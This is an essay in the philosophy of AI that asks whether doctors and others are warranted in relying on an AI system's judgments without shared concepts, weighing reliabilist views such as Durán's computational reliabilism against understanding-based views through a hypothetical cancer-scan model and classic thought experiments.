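# Must an AI Share Human Concepts Before We Are Warranted in Relying on Its Judgments?

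## The question and the four places where concepts can match

Doctors, lenders and courts increasingly act on judgments from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Many of these systems learn their own way of sorting cases by training on large amounts of past data, and nothing in that process guarantees that their categories match any human concept. Philosophers disagree about whether this matters. Some think a good enough record of correct answers is enough to justify relying on a system. Others think the system, its user, or both must grasp the concepts involved.

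Suppose a hospital has a model that takes in a chest scan and returns either "cancer" or "no cancer". The hospital tested it on 10,000 past cases in which biopsies or long follow-up had established whether the patient had cancer, and it was right in 9,700 of them, or 97%. Half of the 10,000 patients had cancer, and the model missed 150 cancers and raised 150 false alarms. The proportion with cancer matters because, if only 300 of the patients had been ill, a program that always returned "no cancer" would also have scored 97%. Engineers have looked inside the model and found the internal categories that most influence its verdicts, and these don't correspond to any medical term. If the model returns "cancer" for a new scan in which the doctor sees nothing wrong, may she rely on that verdict?

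### Reliance, trust and warrant

From here on, relying on an output means believing it or acting on it without checking for oneself that it is correct. A doctor who books surgery based on the verdict relies on it fully. A doctor who orders a biopsy first relies on it only for the weaker claim that this scan deserves a closer look, which needs much less support.

Few would dispute that people can rely on machines. In *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Ferrario (2026) uses a definition from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, in which relying on a person, an artefact or a natural process means acting on the supposition that it will do a certain thing. Sailors rely on the tide in this way. The philosopher Richard Holton adds that people can rely on something happening without believing that it will, as long as they plan around it.

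Most philosophers treat trust as reliance plus something extra, but they disagree about what the extra is. Annette Baier thought it was goodwill. On her view, to trust people is to count on their caring about us, which is why they can betray us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock, which can disappoint its owner by breaking but cannot betray anyone. Katherine Hawley, whose account appears in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, replaces goodwill with commitment. If a man always brings too much lunch to work, his colleague may come to rely on the leftovers, but she has no grounds for complaint on a day when there are none, because he never committed to feeding her.

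On either account, the hospital's model seems a poor candidate for trust. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that an AI system has no goodwill towards patients and no motive to act in their interests, so people can properly rely on it but not trust it. Ferrario instead treats trust as a property of reliance, roughly how little a user needs to monitor a system that she appropriately relies on. The dispute over the word "trust" can stay open here, because a doctor who is sure that the model has no goodwill still has to decide whether to book the surgery, and a model with goodwill but a poor record would not help her patient.

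She needs to know whether her reliance would have warrant. Boyce and Plantinga, in *Proper Functionalism*, use that word for whatever separates knowledge from a belief that merely happens to be true. One of their examples is an ageing forest ranger who judges from his wind chimes that the wind is blowing. He hasn't noticed that he can no longer hear the chimes, but he sometimes hallucinates them, occasionally while the wind is blowing. On those occasions his belief is perfectly reasonable from his perspective, but it is true only by luck. Here, warrant means whatever makes a belief, or reliance on a source, a proper way of getting at the truth and not merely a lucky one.

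Users, like machines, can be right by luck. Suppose two doctors follow the same correct verdict, one because she has read the results of the 10,000 cases and the other because he likes the look of the software. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) counts trust as warranted only when the system's actual trustworthiness causes it. Under this definition, only the first doctor's trust is warranted. Refusing to rely on a system can also be reasonable. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends, on purely epistemic grounds, users who hold back from a system with a poor record or opaque training data.

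Warrant also has to be available before the outcome is known. Researchers who study how people use AI advice define appropriate reliance as following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is useful for evaluating decisions afterwards, but it can't guide a doctor at the bedside. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) make the same point about every measure that depends on known correct answers. They argue that nobody has those answers at the moment of decision, and that if somebody did, the model's prediction would be redundant. The doctor does have the model's past performance, which the three authors treat as evidence that the process is reliable.

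Warrant for believing the verdict may not be enough to warrant acting on it. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, summarising an argument about opaque medical algorithms, gives two possible reasons. Action may call for stricter standards than belief, and reliability is only one of the things that make a system fit to follow.

### Concepts and opacity

People who ask whether an AI "shares our concepts" can mean different things, because philosophers disagree about what a concept is. *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence 2023) sets out the main options. Most cognitive scientists start from the view that concepts are mental representations, which in many versions are something like words in an inner language. On another view, concepts are abstract objects, the meanings that words express. On the abilities view, concepts are abilities, so having the concept of a cat might amount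 to being able to tell cats from other things and draw some conclusions about them.

The abilities view is the useful one here, mostly because we can test an ability from outside. For present purposes, a concept is an ability to sort cases, including new ones, and to draw inferences from the sorting. A doctor who has the concept of cancer can recognise tumours unlike any she has seen, and she then expects them to grow, worries about the lymph nodes and starts to think about treatment. The hospital's model sorts cases very well but draws no such inferences. Whether its label "cancer" means the same as hers is a separate question.

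According to Margolis and Laurence, critics of the abilities view complain that it gives little account of mental processes and that inner representations may best explain the abilities after all. The view's defenders also tend to reserve concepts for cognitive agents, which might rule the model out by definition. The working definition above omits that restriction because it would settle much of the dispute without argument.

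A system is opaque when people cannot follow its route from input to output in terms they understand. The most cited definition comes from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, and Greif examines it closely in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*. A process is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not then know everything about it that is epistemically relevant. It is essentially opaque if the agent's own nature makes such knowledge impossible. Opacity therefore depends on the agent, and the hospital's model may be much less opaque to the engineer who built it than to the doctor. Greif also discusses a distinction between not knowing how a model operates and not knowing what it represents. An engineer could trace every calculation in the hospital's model and still not know what one of its categories represents.

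Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) raise that possibility for large language models in *Xeno-Interpretability*. Investigators might locate an internal category, measure when it is active and learn what interfering with it does, yet be unable to state the distinction it draws because no adequate human concept exists. Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that there are more possible distinctions than finite descriptions can express, but they leave it as an empirical question whether trained models use any of the inexpressible ones. The hospital case assumes only that medicine has no term for certain categories, and perhaps somebody will coin one.

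### Target, grounds, similarity and reasons

Conceptual match means agreement between human and AI concepts, and it can hold or fail in four places.

One is the target, the property in the world that users take the output to report. In the hospital the target is cancer, and because biopsies and follow-up supplied the correct answers, the model's score measures how well it detects cancer. If the engineers had instead trained and tested the model on what a senior radiologist had written in each file, the score would measure how well it predicts that radiologist's opinion, even if the model still scored 97% and weighed exactly the shadows and edges that radiologists weigh. The written opinion would be a proxy label, a recorded quantity that takes the place of the target in training or testing.

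*Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal". About 1,120 showed people without convictions, and the rest showed people who had been convicted or were wanted for crimes. The network used facial traits such as the distance between the eyes and the curve of the mouth, and it sorted about 95% of the photographs correctly. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally detected some real difference between the two sets. Durán objects that the score may justify calling the output technically correct, but nothing about a face justifies believing that its owner is a criminal. The labels are also a problem, because a conviction records what a court decided, which may differ from what the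 person did.

The grounds are the features and internal categories from which a system derives its output. Wu and Zhang's network used traits that anyone can name, but it had the wrong target. The grounds of the hospital's model match nothing in a radiology textbook, even though its target is right. A mismatch in the grounds often occurs together with opacity, but the two are different, because a model could be using the same features as a radiologist without anyone having discovered it.

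Concepts can also match in which cases they count as similar. Two sorters can agree about every case so far and still group cases differently. To the doctor, scans of one lung from two makes of scanner are nearly the same picture, but the model may treat them as very different. If all 10,000 past scans came from a single make, she could not tell this from the record. This matters to her decision because her argument from the record is that the new case is like the old ones, and she is the one judging the likeness. Agreement about similarity also doesn't require agreement about the grounds for it, since a model might group scans just as a radiologist would while using features that no radiologist could describe.

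The last place where concepts can match is in the reasons offered for a verdict. Suppose the hospital buys an add-on that outlines part of the scan and prints "irregular nodule" beside the verdict. Every radiologist uses those words, but they may come from a separate program from the one that reached the verdict. Durán describes a well-known tool of this kind called LIME, which fits a simple model to a complicated one's behaviour around a single case. If the complicated model classes a patient as having flu, LIME might list sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. According to *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026), an explanatory model can never correspond perfectly to the original. That seems right at least for the hospital's model, since an explanation in familiar words has to replace or leave out whatever was unfamiliar.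 So the reasons can match human concepts even when the grounds do not. The opposite is also common, as when an experienced doctor relies on textbook signs but gives no reasons.

### Necessary, useful or owed

Someone who says the hospital's model should share the doctor's concepts could be making any of three claims, and an argument for one may not support the others.

The boldest claim is that her reliance is unwarranted without a match, however long the track record grows. One clear case of warranted reliance without the match would refute this. How plausible the claim is also depends on which match it requires. Few people would defend relying on a verdict about the wrong target, so a match in the target is easy to accept as a requirement. The main disagreement is over the grounds and how much of them anyone has to understand.

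A more modest claim is that a conceptual match is evidence of reliability. If the model relied on nodules and their edges, the doctor would have a reason beyond the score to expect it to do well tomorrow, because doctors already know something about why those features go with cancer. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) holds that a track record, meaning the observed rate and kinds of correct and incorrect outputs, is too coarse to tell a trustworthy model from an untrustworthy one when both score 95%. On this view, the difference between them will involve the sort of thing people mean by understanding, such as a grasp of what would happen if the facts were different. The point about coarseness is a good one, but alone it supports only the evidential claim, because it shows only that the doctor could use more information than the score. A further argument is needed to show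 that other evidence, such as tests on more varied patients, could never serve the same purpose.

The remaining claim is that hospitals, lenders and courts owe the people affected some kind of match, most obviously in the reasons they offer. A patient facing surgery may be entitled to an explanation he can follow and argue with. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) makes the related argument that people may still be accountable for a decision when AI performs the task more accurately, and that they therefore need understanding suited to their responsibility, though not full comprehension of every discovery. The obligation to the people affected can remain even when reliance on the AI is fully warranted. If the record justifies the doctor's belief, that belief stays justified while the patient waits for an explanation. Nor would giving him a clear, honest explanation improve a bad model.

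The main dispute is whether an AI must share our concepts before we are warranted in relying on it. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when the process that produced it tends to yield true beliefs, so a doctor with good evidence that a model is reliable may rely on it whatever its internal categories are. They can accept that matching concepts are evidence of reliability, and that hospitals owe patients reasons, without holding that warrant requires a match.

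Defenders of understanding-based views hold that we are warranted in relying on an AI's judgments only if the AI, its user or both understand the relevant concepts, so 9,700 right answers out of 10,000 are not enough on their own. They disagree about who must understand the concepts and how well.

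## The case that proven reliability is enough

Reliabilism began as a theory of ordinary human belief. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Alvin Goldman (1979) wanted to explain why some ways of forming beliefs are good and others bad. His examples of good ones were perception, memory, introspection and sound reasoning, and his examples of bad ones were wishful thinking, guesswork, hasty generalisation and confused reasoning. He argued that the good ones are good because they are reliable, meaning that they mostly lead to the truth, whereas the bad ones often lead to error. Philosophers call his theory process reliabilism.

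The theory also explains why some beliefs are more justified than others. Someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing that she saw one than someone who caught a glimpse from far away, and close looks produce fewer mistakes. Goldman didn't require perfect reliability, so a justified belief can be false. He also didn't require people to be able to say what justifies their beliefs. Someone who learned a fact from excellent evidence can still be justified in believing it long after forgetting the evidence.

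Process reliabilism sets no condition on the categories a process uses, and that seems right about people. A man who recognises his sister in a crowd relies on visual processing he can't describe, and the features his brain uses may well have no names. If warrant required understanding those features, hardly anyone would be warranted in believing what they see.

The theory doesn't apply directly to the hospital's model, though. Goldman, with some hesitation, limited belief-forming processes to events inside the believer's nervous system, and the model is outside the doctor's. She infers that the patient has cancer from the model's verdict and what she remembers about its record. Goldman called such a process conditionally reliable when true premises lead to true conclusions often enough. If the process is conditionally reliable and its premises are justified, its conclusions are justified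 too. So on his account, whether the doctor's belief is justified depends largely on what she has good reason to believe about the model.

### Computational reliabilism

*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) treats a computer simulation as part of the process by which a scientist forms a belief. Suppose she is justified in believing the simulation's result only if she can check every step that led to it. The machine may discard many of the steps as it runs, and even with a complete printout she wouldn't live long enough to check them all, so nobody would be justified in believing the results of most computational science. Durán and Formanek reject the requirement. On their view, called computational reliabilism, people are justified in believing a result when their belief comes from a reliable computational process.

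The evidence of reliability then has to come from somewhere other than the steps, and they give four sources. The first is verification and validation. Verification compares a program's answers with known solutions, and validation compares them with experimental data. The second is robustness analysis, which investigates whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact of, say, a poor simplification. The third is the history of which methods have worked and failed, and the fourth is expert knowledge.

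Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, extend the view to medicine. They imagine a system called dose-AI that calculates chemotherapy doses, and argue that its reliability justifies staff in believing a dose is right. They also argue against relying on explanations of the algorithm instead. Explanations of an opaque algorithm often come from a second program that displays, for example, a heat map of the parts of an image that mattered. But the second program may be opaque too, and it could leave out important variables. Explaining it might take a third program, and so on. Durán and Jongsma conclude that transparency moves the problem without solving it.

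That argument works well against add-on tools such as LIME. It is weaker against a model that people can read directly, such as a checklist that adds up points for age, smoking and nodule size, because no second program is involved. Durán and Jongsma suspect that insisting on such models would defeat the purpose of medical AI. That may be true, but it is a point about how useful the models are. Users of the checklist might still have a kind of warrant that the hospital's doctor lacks.

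Durán has since set out the two approaches as rival definitions. Under the transparency definition, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if someone has shown, directly or indirectly, the path through the algorithm that led to the output, and the person has reasons to believe that this was the path. Under the reliabilist definition, the person is justified if and only if a reliable algorithm produced the output. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, and its developers must have specified, coded and maintained it to do so using what Durán calls reliability indicators.

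Durán's main example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical papers and databases for promising drugs. In 2020 a team led by Peter Richardson used it to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. A defender of transparency would justify this result by tracing how the system reached it, including which proteins the drug blocks and why other drugs ranked lower. Durán would instead justify it with three types of indicator.

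The first type is technical performance, which covers accuracy, error rates, and how well the system handles data, including new kinds. In one past failure, the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine gave patients overdoses of radiation because its makers hadn't tested the software thoroughly and operators couldn't understand its error messages.

Durán's second type, scientific practice, is how well developers have built a field's concepts, theories and expert knowledge into the algorithm. BenevolentAI did well on this count because it used a graph of known causal relationships between diseases, genes and drugs.

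The third type is social and concerns whether the relevant communities accept an algorithm and its outputs after debate, testing and attempted replication. When Richardson's team announced its result, other researchers objected that baricitinib might weaken the body's defences against viruses and harm patients with poor immune systems. The team largely accepted this restriction, and later laboratory tests supported its belief in the drug.

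The scientific indicators seem to make human concepts necessary again. Durán thinks that an algorithm doing "just a bunch of data analysis" is unlikely to merit scientific credentials, however accurate it is. Taken alone, this would count heavily against the hospital's model, whose internal categories correspond to no medical term. But he allows that if a purely statistical version of BenevolentAI had picked out a drug, researchers could still become justified in believing the result by assessing it against what they know about the disease and running clinical trials. Biopsies and follow-up can do something similar for the hospital's model. So Durán's quite demanding version of reliabilism requires human concepts for assessing an algorithm's outputs, but not necessarily in the algorithm's grounds for them.

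### Why a good score is not yet reliability

Goldman wrote that a reliable process "tends" to produce truths. He noted that "tends" could refer either to how often the process actually gets things right in the long run or to its propensity, meaning how often it would get things right in situations that might arise. He left the meaning vague because he thought our ordinary idea of justification is vague too, but Durán chooses propensity.

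On Durán's view, the 9,700 correct verdicts are evidence that the hospital's model is reliable, but its reliability consists in its propensity to be right about other scans. A doctor who diagnoses ten patients by tossing a coin and happens to be right every time has a perfect record, but his propensity to be right is no better than chance. A well-made thermometer has an excellent propensity to be right even before it is taken out of its box and used. Defining reliability as a propensity seems right, because the next patient needs to know what the model would do with her scan. But it makes reliability harder to establish, since nobody can observe a propensity directly and somebody has to decide which possible cases count.

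Durán illustrates the point with Wu and Zhang's network for sorting photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal", which had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.954. This means that, given one random photograph from the criminal set and one from the other set, the network has a 95.4% chance of giving the first a higher score for criminality. Durán describes this as classifying faces correctly about 95% of the time, but the share of correct verdicts also depends on the score above which the network labels a photograph "criminal". The result was still impressive, and it held up when Wu and Zhang retrained the network and changed its design.

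Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, still thinks the network was unreliable. Developers can manufacture a high score by selecting data and tuning settings, and Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of planets well but was wrong about how they move. He mainly objects that the network's categories had no connection with what anyone knows about crime, such as its social causes, the psychology of offenders or the laws that determine who counts as an offender. He calls this using an incorrect indicator. Wu and Zhang used high accuracy, a technical indicator, to support a claim that needed scientific indicators.

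There are two faults here. The first concerns the network's propensity to get new cases right. If people in one set of photographs happened to smile a little more, the network could have learned to detect smiles, done very well on these photographs and then failed on new ones. Retraining it with random labels would not have revealed the problem, because a difference in smiling is a real difference between the sets. The second fault is that the network has the wrong target, which would remain true however well it did on new photographs.

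Reliabilists can accept both criticisms without changing their theory. A process is reliable only at particular tasks, and the network had no track record of identifying who had committed crimes. But Durán means his objection to judging criminality from faces to hold however accurate the network is. It is very unlikely, but a network could correctly predict from childhood photographs which people would later commit crimes, and do so in many countries for decades. A strict process reliabilist should say that we could then justifiably believe its next prediction, even if acting on it would be unfair. Durán would presumably want criminologists to make some sense of the predictions first.

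The strict view seems better here, since such a record would be strong evidence that criminologists had missed something. Their existing knowledge would still make the record so improbable that people should look very hard for a flaw before accepting it. But in that case scientific knowledge is evidence about reliability rather than a separate requirement.

### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

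Reliabilists can cite medicine as a precedent. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London used cases of this kind to defend opaque algorithms. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski take him to argue that our knowledge of drugs resembles machine learning in three ways. It rests on associations between a treatment and an outcome, depends little on theory, and leaves the steps in between largely unknown. Medicine compensates for this with randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who receives the drug. If trials can warrant prescribing a drug that nobody fully understands, suitable tests might also warrant relying on an opaque algorithm.

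This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that ignorance of a mechanism always rules out warrant. Ratti and Zuchowski are sympathetic, but they argue that the three features don't imply that trials will work. Trials turned out to work for drugs in spite of those features, so the comparison suggests a promising strategy for AI but doesn't guarantee its success. Some researchers are already pursuing this strategy with trials of medical systems.

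They also stress that drug testing produces much more than a molecule. London and Jonathan Kimmelman had argued that a drug is therapeutic only under certain conditions, such as the right dose, timing and kind of patient, and that testing is a search for those conditions. Ratti and Zuchowski therefore distinguish ensemble-reliability from use-reliability. A drug has ensemble-reliability if it works under the conditions that testing has established. It has use-reliability if it works in a new setting, which a doctor can expect only when her patient's circumstances are similar enough to those conditions.

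An algorithm would need to come with the same kind of information, including its intended users, training data, error rates and purpose. Testing a tool as an aid to doctors, for example, doesn't show that it can make decisions without them. Some of this information may concern the grounds for the algorithm's judgments. Suppose a model learned to recognise COVID-19 by symptoms that were common early in the pandemic. As the virus mutated, those symptoms might become rarer and the model less accurate. Doctors could anticipate this much more easily if they knew which symptoms the model used.

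Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many algorithms change as they receive new data. Someone therefore has to keep testing an algorithm after a hospital has bought it. They add that how aspirin works is a natural fact, while how an algorithm works depends on us. This may be a reason to ask more of developers, but it doesn't obviously affect whether a doctor's belief is warranted.

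A more important difference for the question of shared concepts is that a doctor can misunderstand what a model's output means, while aspirin has no meaning to misunderstand. To prescribe aspirin, she needs to believe only that patients like this one tend to do better with it. When she relies on the hospital's model, she comes to believe that this patient has cancer, because "cancer" is the word on the screen. If a trial found that patients live longer in hospitals that use the model, that would be an excellent reason to use it, but it would not show that the word refers to cancer. The comparison with drugs therefore supports relying on a system with unfamiliar grounds, but leaves open whether its target is the one users have in mind.

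### Opaque experts and the double standard

Human experts can be opaque too. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, observes that people bet on chess experts because of their past results, without being able to follow their thinking, and that doctors trust electrocardiogram machines, which record the heart's electrical activity, without knowing how they work. The chess example is better because nobody, including the grandmasters themselves, can fully explain how grandmasters notice good moves, whereas doctors can rely on engineers who understand electrocardiogram machines.

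In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues questioned whether AI should have to meet a higher standard of transparency than people do. According to Durán and Jongsma, Zerilli's group also rejected the assumption that we can effectively inspect human decisions. A radiologist, for example, might sincerely say that an irregular edge made her suspicious but be mistaken about what caught her eye. Durán and Jongsma use the group's argument to defend holding physicians responsible for decisions made with opaque systems. In 2022 Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard, arguing that some kinds of situation call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

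A double standard has some merit, because we know a lot about people in general. Radiologists have similar eyes, brains and training, and they tend to make mistakes that other radiologists can anticipate. The hospital's model works very differently, so we may learn less about the next case from 1,000 of its correct verdicts than from 1,000 of a radiologist's. But this is a reason to test the model more, and to understand it only if testing can't fill the gap.

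In one way, software is easier to test than people are. Shen points out that a program with fixed random settings always gives the same output for the same input, so testers can run it as often as they like on whatever cases they choose. He concludes that the ability to run a model at will is necessary and sufficient for trust, and that the ability to interpret its inner workings is neither. He accepts, though, that interpretation can reduce the amount of data needed and can help when people haven't fully specified what they want from a system. The first point is significant for a rare disease, where there may be only a few hundred scans to test on.

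### The clairvoyant and Truetemp

Two thought experiments challenge pure reliabilism. Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, who has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. One day his clairvoyance produces the true belief that the President is in New York. In Keith Lehrer's case, a surgeon secretly implants a device in Mr Truetemp's brain that accurately measures the temperature and gives him true beliefs about it, such as that it is now 104 degrees. He doesn't know why he keeps thinking about the temperature, and he never checks a thermometer.

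Both men form beliefs by reliable processes, but many philosophers doubt that either is justified. In *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, Rabinowitz (2006) takes the problem of clairvoyance to indicate that reliability is not sufficient for justification.

Goldman had already dealt with a similar case. Jones has accurate memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia and that the memories are nearly all mistaken. Jones still trusts his memories. Goldman agreed that Jones isn't justified, because he ignores evidence that should have made him stop. He therefore added the condition that no other reliable process available to the believer, such as properly weighing the evidence he already has, would have led him to give up the belief. This may not help with Norman, who has no evidence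 about clairvoyance to ignore, though perhaps he should be suspicious of any belief that pops into his head.

People who use AI can be in a much better position than Norman because they can know the system's record. In a note, Goldman considered an imaginary world in which wishful thinking is reliable. He wrote that if people there learned this from experience and regularly based their beliefs on what they had learned, those beliefs would be justified without difficulty.

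Suppose Norman, the clairvoyant, had written down 10,000 of his hunches, checked them against the news and found that 9,700 were right. He would still have no idea how they arise, but he would now have a good reason to believe the next one. So he originally lacked evidence that his hunches were reliable, and he could get it without understanding them. A doctor who has read the results of the hospital's tests of the software has this kind of evidence, but one who just likes the look of the software doesn't.

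This reply requires more than reliability, because the user must also have reasons to think that the system is reliable. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, note that Durán and Formanek already demand such reasons, which makes computational reliabilism a hybrid theory. The user also needs some understanding to use a track record. Norman couldn't have checked his hunch about the President without knowing what it meant, and the doctor has to know what cancer is and what the testers counted as cancer. But this is an understanding of the target, which she can have without understanding the grounds for the judgment.

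Many doctors and nearly all patients will never read the test results. Schmidt and Blatt argue that most people have to rely on certifiers, institutions that assess systems against accepted standards. Certifiers need some information about how a system works to know what errors to look for.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that computational reliabilists measure the reliability of the wrong thing, because the whole process that leads to a person's belief has to be reliable, including how she interprets the output. If a robot's screen reads "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door ahead, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. On this view, the hospital can't infer from the model's 97% score that doctors who use it will be right 97% of the time. Schmidt and Blatt add that the required level of reliability should rise with the moral stakes. Philosophers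 disagree about whether stakes can affect justification itself or only how sure a doctor should be before she acts.

### From believing to acting

Durán and Jongsma conclude that justified belief in an algorithm's results is necessary for acting on them but not sufficient, since doctors and patients still have to weigh risks and values. They discuss an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop late-onset sepsis, a life-threatening infection. If it detects a raised risk, some doctors will give antibiotics at once. Others will wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups are putting safety first, and both can accept the prediction. Reliabilists can agree that an algorithm's reliability does not by itself justify a physician in acting, because their theory is about what to believe.

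Véliz and colleagues doubt that beliefs can be neatly separated from values in medicine. A diagnostic algorithm may contain assumptions about what counts as a healthy body, and one that recommends chemotherapy may contain assumptions about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life. If the algorithm is opaque, the doctor and patient may be unable to identify these assumptions.

Véliz and colleagues also worry that a reliable algorithm can become unreliable. In their example, patients in one neighbourhood live near a toxic factory, and when their scans are unclear an algorithm rightly leans towards diagnosing a serious cancer. The factory closes, but the algorithm still leans towards that diagnosis, and some patients have operations they don't need. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal this, because unnecessary treatment is hard to spot in an individual patient.

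Their most awkward criticism is that Durán and Jongsma are inconsistent about transparency. Durán and Jongsma say that computational reliabilism doesn't require it, but in one passage they call it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an opaque algorithm is reliable. If transparency is necessary, computational reliabilism is not an alternative to it. In *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) repeat that their approach doesn't require opening up the algorithm, but they neither withdraw nor explain the passage. The best reading is probably that they treat information about inner workings as one helpful indicator among others, since their arguments don't support anything stronger.

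The rest of the reply makes the theory more flexible. Durán and Jongsma say their list of indicators was never meant to be complete, and they are willing to add measures of uncertainty in a system's outputs, which another commentator, Thomas Grote, had discussed. They also set minimum requirements for physicians, who don't have to be programmers but should understand the input data and its quality and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable given the diagnostic procedure.

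This last requirement is hard to combine with the rest of the view. The hospital's doctor sees nothing wrong with the scan, so "cancer" may not look like a reasonable verdict to her. If she rejects verdicts for that reason, she will lose the benefit of the model in the cases where it detects something she can't. Under a weaker requirement, she would check what she can judge, such as whether the scan is clear and whether the patient is similar to those in the test. She could then use her understanding to decide whether the model's record applies, even if she can't see what the model has detected.

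## The case that reliance needs shared understanding

Reliabilists would let the hospital's doctor rely on a model whose internal categories she can't name, as long as she has good evidence that it is reliable. Defenders of understanding-based views think she needs something more. Some say the AI itself must grasp the relevant concepts, so nobody should rely on a model to diagnose cancer unless it has some idea of what cancer is. Others say the doctor must grasp the concepts the AI uses. Either requirement can be met without the other, since an AI might understand cancer better than any doctor but in terms no doctor could follow, and a doctor can fully understand a paper checklist, which has no understanding of its own.

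### Must the AI grasp the concepts?

In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi imagines a doctor who has never encountered a body and has learned how diagnoses usually sound by reading millions of patient reports. He thinks large language models, which learn from text, are in much the same position. He and his colleagues asked 50 people and six models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. Even when the models gave ratings similar to people's, their justifications reflected patterns in language, whereas people referred to facts, past events and their own experience. He concludes that models can match human judgments without reasoning as humans do, and that they can't check their outputs against the world.

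The experiment does not fully support the conclusion. A model's stated justification may not accurately reflect how it reached its rating, and a model connected to a search engine or laboratory instrument can check some of its outputs.

There is also a good argument that some AI systems could have our concepts. It assumes that what a system's internal states represent depends on what the system is for. A program built only to predict the next word needs information about words. A chatbot built to advise patients has to get diagnoses right, so it needs to keep track of patients' rashes and headaches, and some of its internal states would therefore represent them. Having concepts also requires being able to recombine them. Anyone who can think that this skin is red and that leaf is green can also think that this skin is green, and a chatbot that copes with unusual combinations of symptoms would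 need a similar ability.

In the 1970s the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge argued that people can have concepts they only partly understand. Burge's example is a man who thinks his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, so he is wrong, but his belief is still about arthritis because he uses the word as part of a community and would accept correction from a doctor. A chatbot that has never had a headache might share our concept of one in the same way, if it learns the word "headache" from people and changes how it uses the word when they correct it.

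This makes concepts fairly easy to have. The man with the sore thigh has the concept of arthritis, but we shouldn't rely on him for a diagnosis. The hospital's model only sorts scans, so it probably lacks the concept of cancer however many tumours it finds. If warrant required the AI to have the concept, the doctor could never rely on this model, which is right 97% of the time, but she might be warranted in relying on a chatbot that was right 80% of the time. Defenders of the view need the AI to have more than the concept, and they may also have trouble testing for it. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) suggests that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any natural intelligence, and that these patterns may reveal something essential to what we mean by "concept".

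The valuable thing may be judgment, which Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes in *Reckoning and Judgment* (2019) from reckoning, the kind of calculation at which computers excel. Judgment is careful, dispassionate thought that suits the situation and that the thinker backs with ethical commitment and responsible action. In Scientific American's *What’s Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, Smith gives the example of seeming to see his coffee cup jump two inches into the air. He wouldn't believe it, because he knows that cups don't do that. He would suspect that he had blinked or that someone had jostled the desk, and he would try to find the mistake. He thinks only a system that can tell appearance from reality, and cares about the difference, could do the same.

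It would be good if AI systems cared about the truth, but people who care a great deal about it are often less accurate than machines that only calculate. We rely on a pocket calculator's sums without asking a mathematician to confirm them, even though the mathematician is more committed to the truth. Smith could reply that sums need only reckoning, while other tasks need judgment. He would then have to explain how to tell which tasks are which, since a task like reading a scan may seem to need judgment only until a machine does it well.

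In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) make the more practical argument that we can't align an AI's values with ours until we have aligned its concepts. An adult and a young child will find it hard to agree on a fair division of juice if the child thinks the taller glass always holds more. One of their examples from AI is a classifier that learned to apply the label "wolf" to the snow behind the wolves in pictures. They hope that systems with our concepts would make fewer of the "weird" mistakes that people wouldn't make.

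The wolf classifier is a bad source, but its developers could have discovered this by testing it on wolves standing on grass. And sometimes we want an AI to be weird. As Rane and colleagues mention, the Go program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players partly through a move he said no human would have made. Anyone who had studied AlphaGo's results had excellent reason to copy that move before understanding it. So sharing our concepts may make an AI more predictable, but at least in Go, we can be warranted in relying on an AI that doesn't share them.

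*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* defends asking what an AI understands in more detail. It mainly argues that we need the idea of understanding to decide whom to trust. Without using the word "understanding", a doctor might ask whether a model is sensitive to the causes of a disease, whether it copes with unfamiliar cases, and whether its answers to related questions fit together. These are the same things philosophers have in mind when they talk about understanding.

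The paper then defines what understanding would be in a language model. The model needs what the paper calls sound circuitry, roughly a set of internal parts that mirror how things in some domain depend on one another and that would reliably produce correct answers because of this match. The case at hand must also activate this circuitry in the right way, and the circuitry must control the output. These conditions can fail separately. A model may contain an excellent procedure that it doesn't use, or that cruder shortcuts override.

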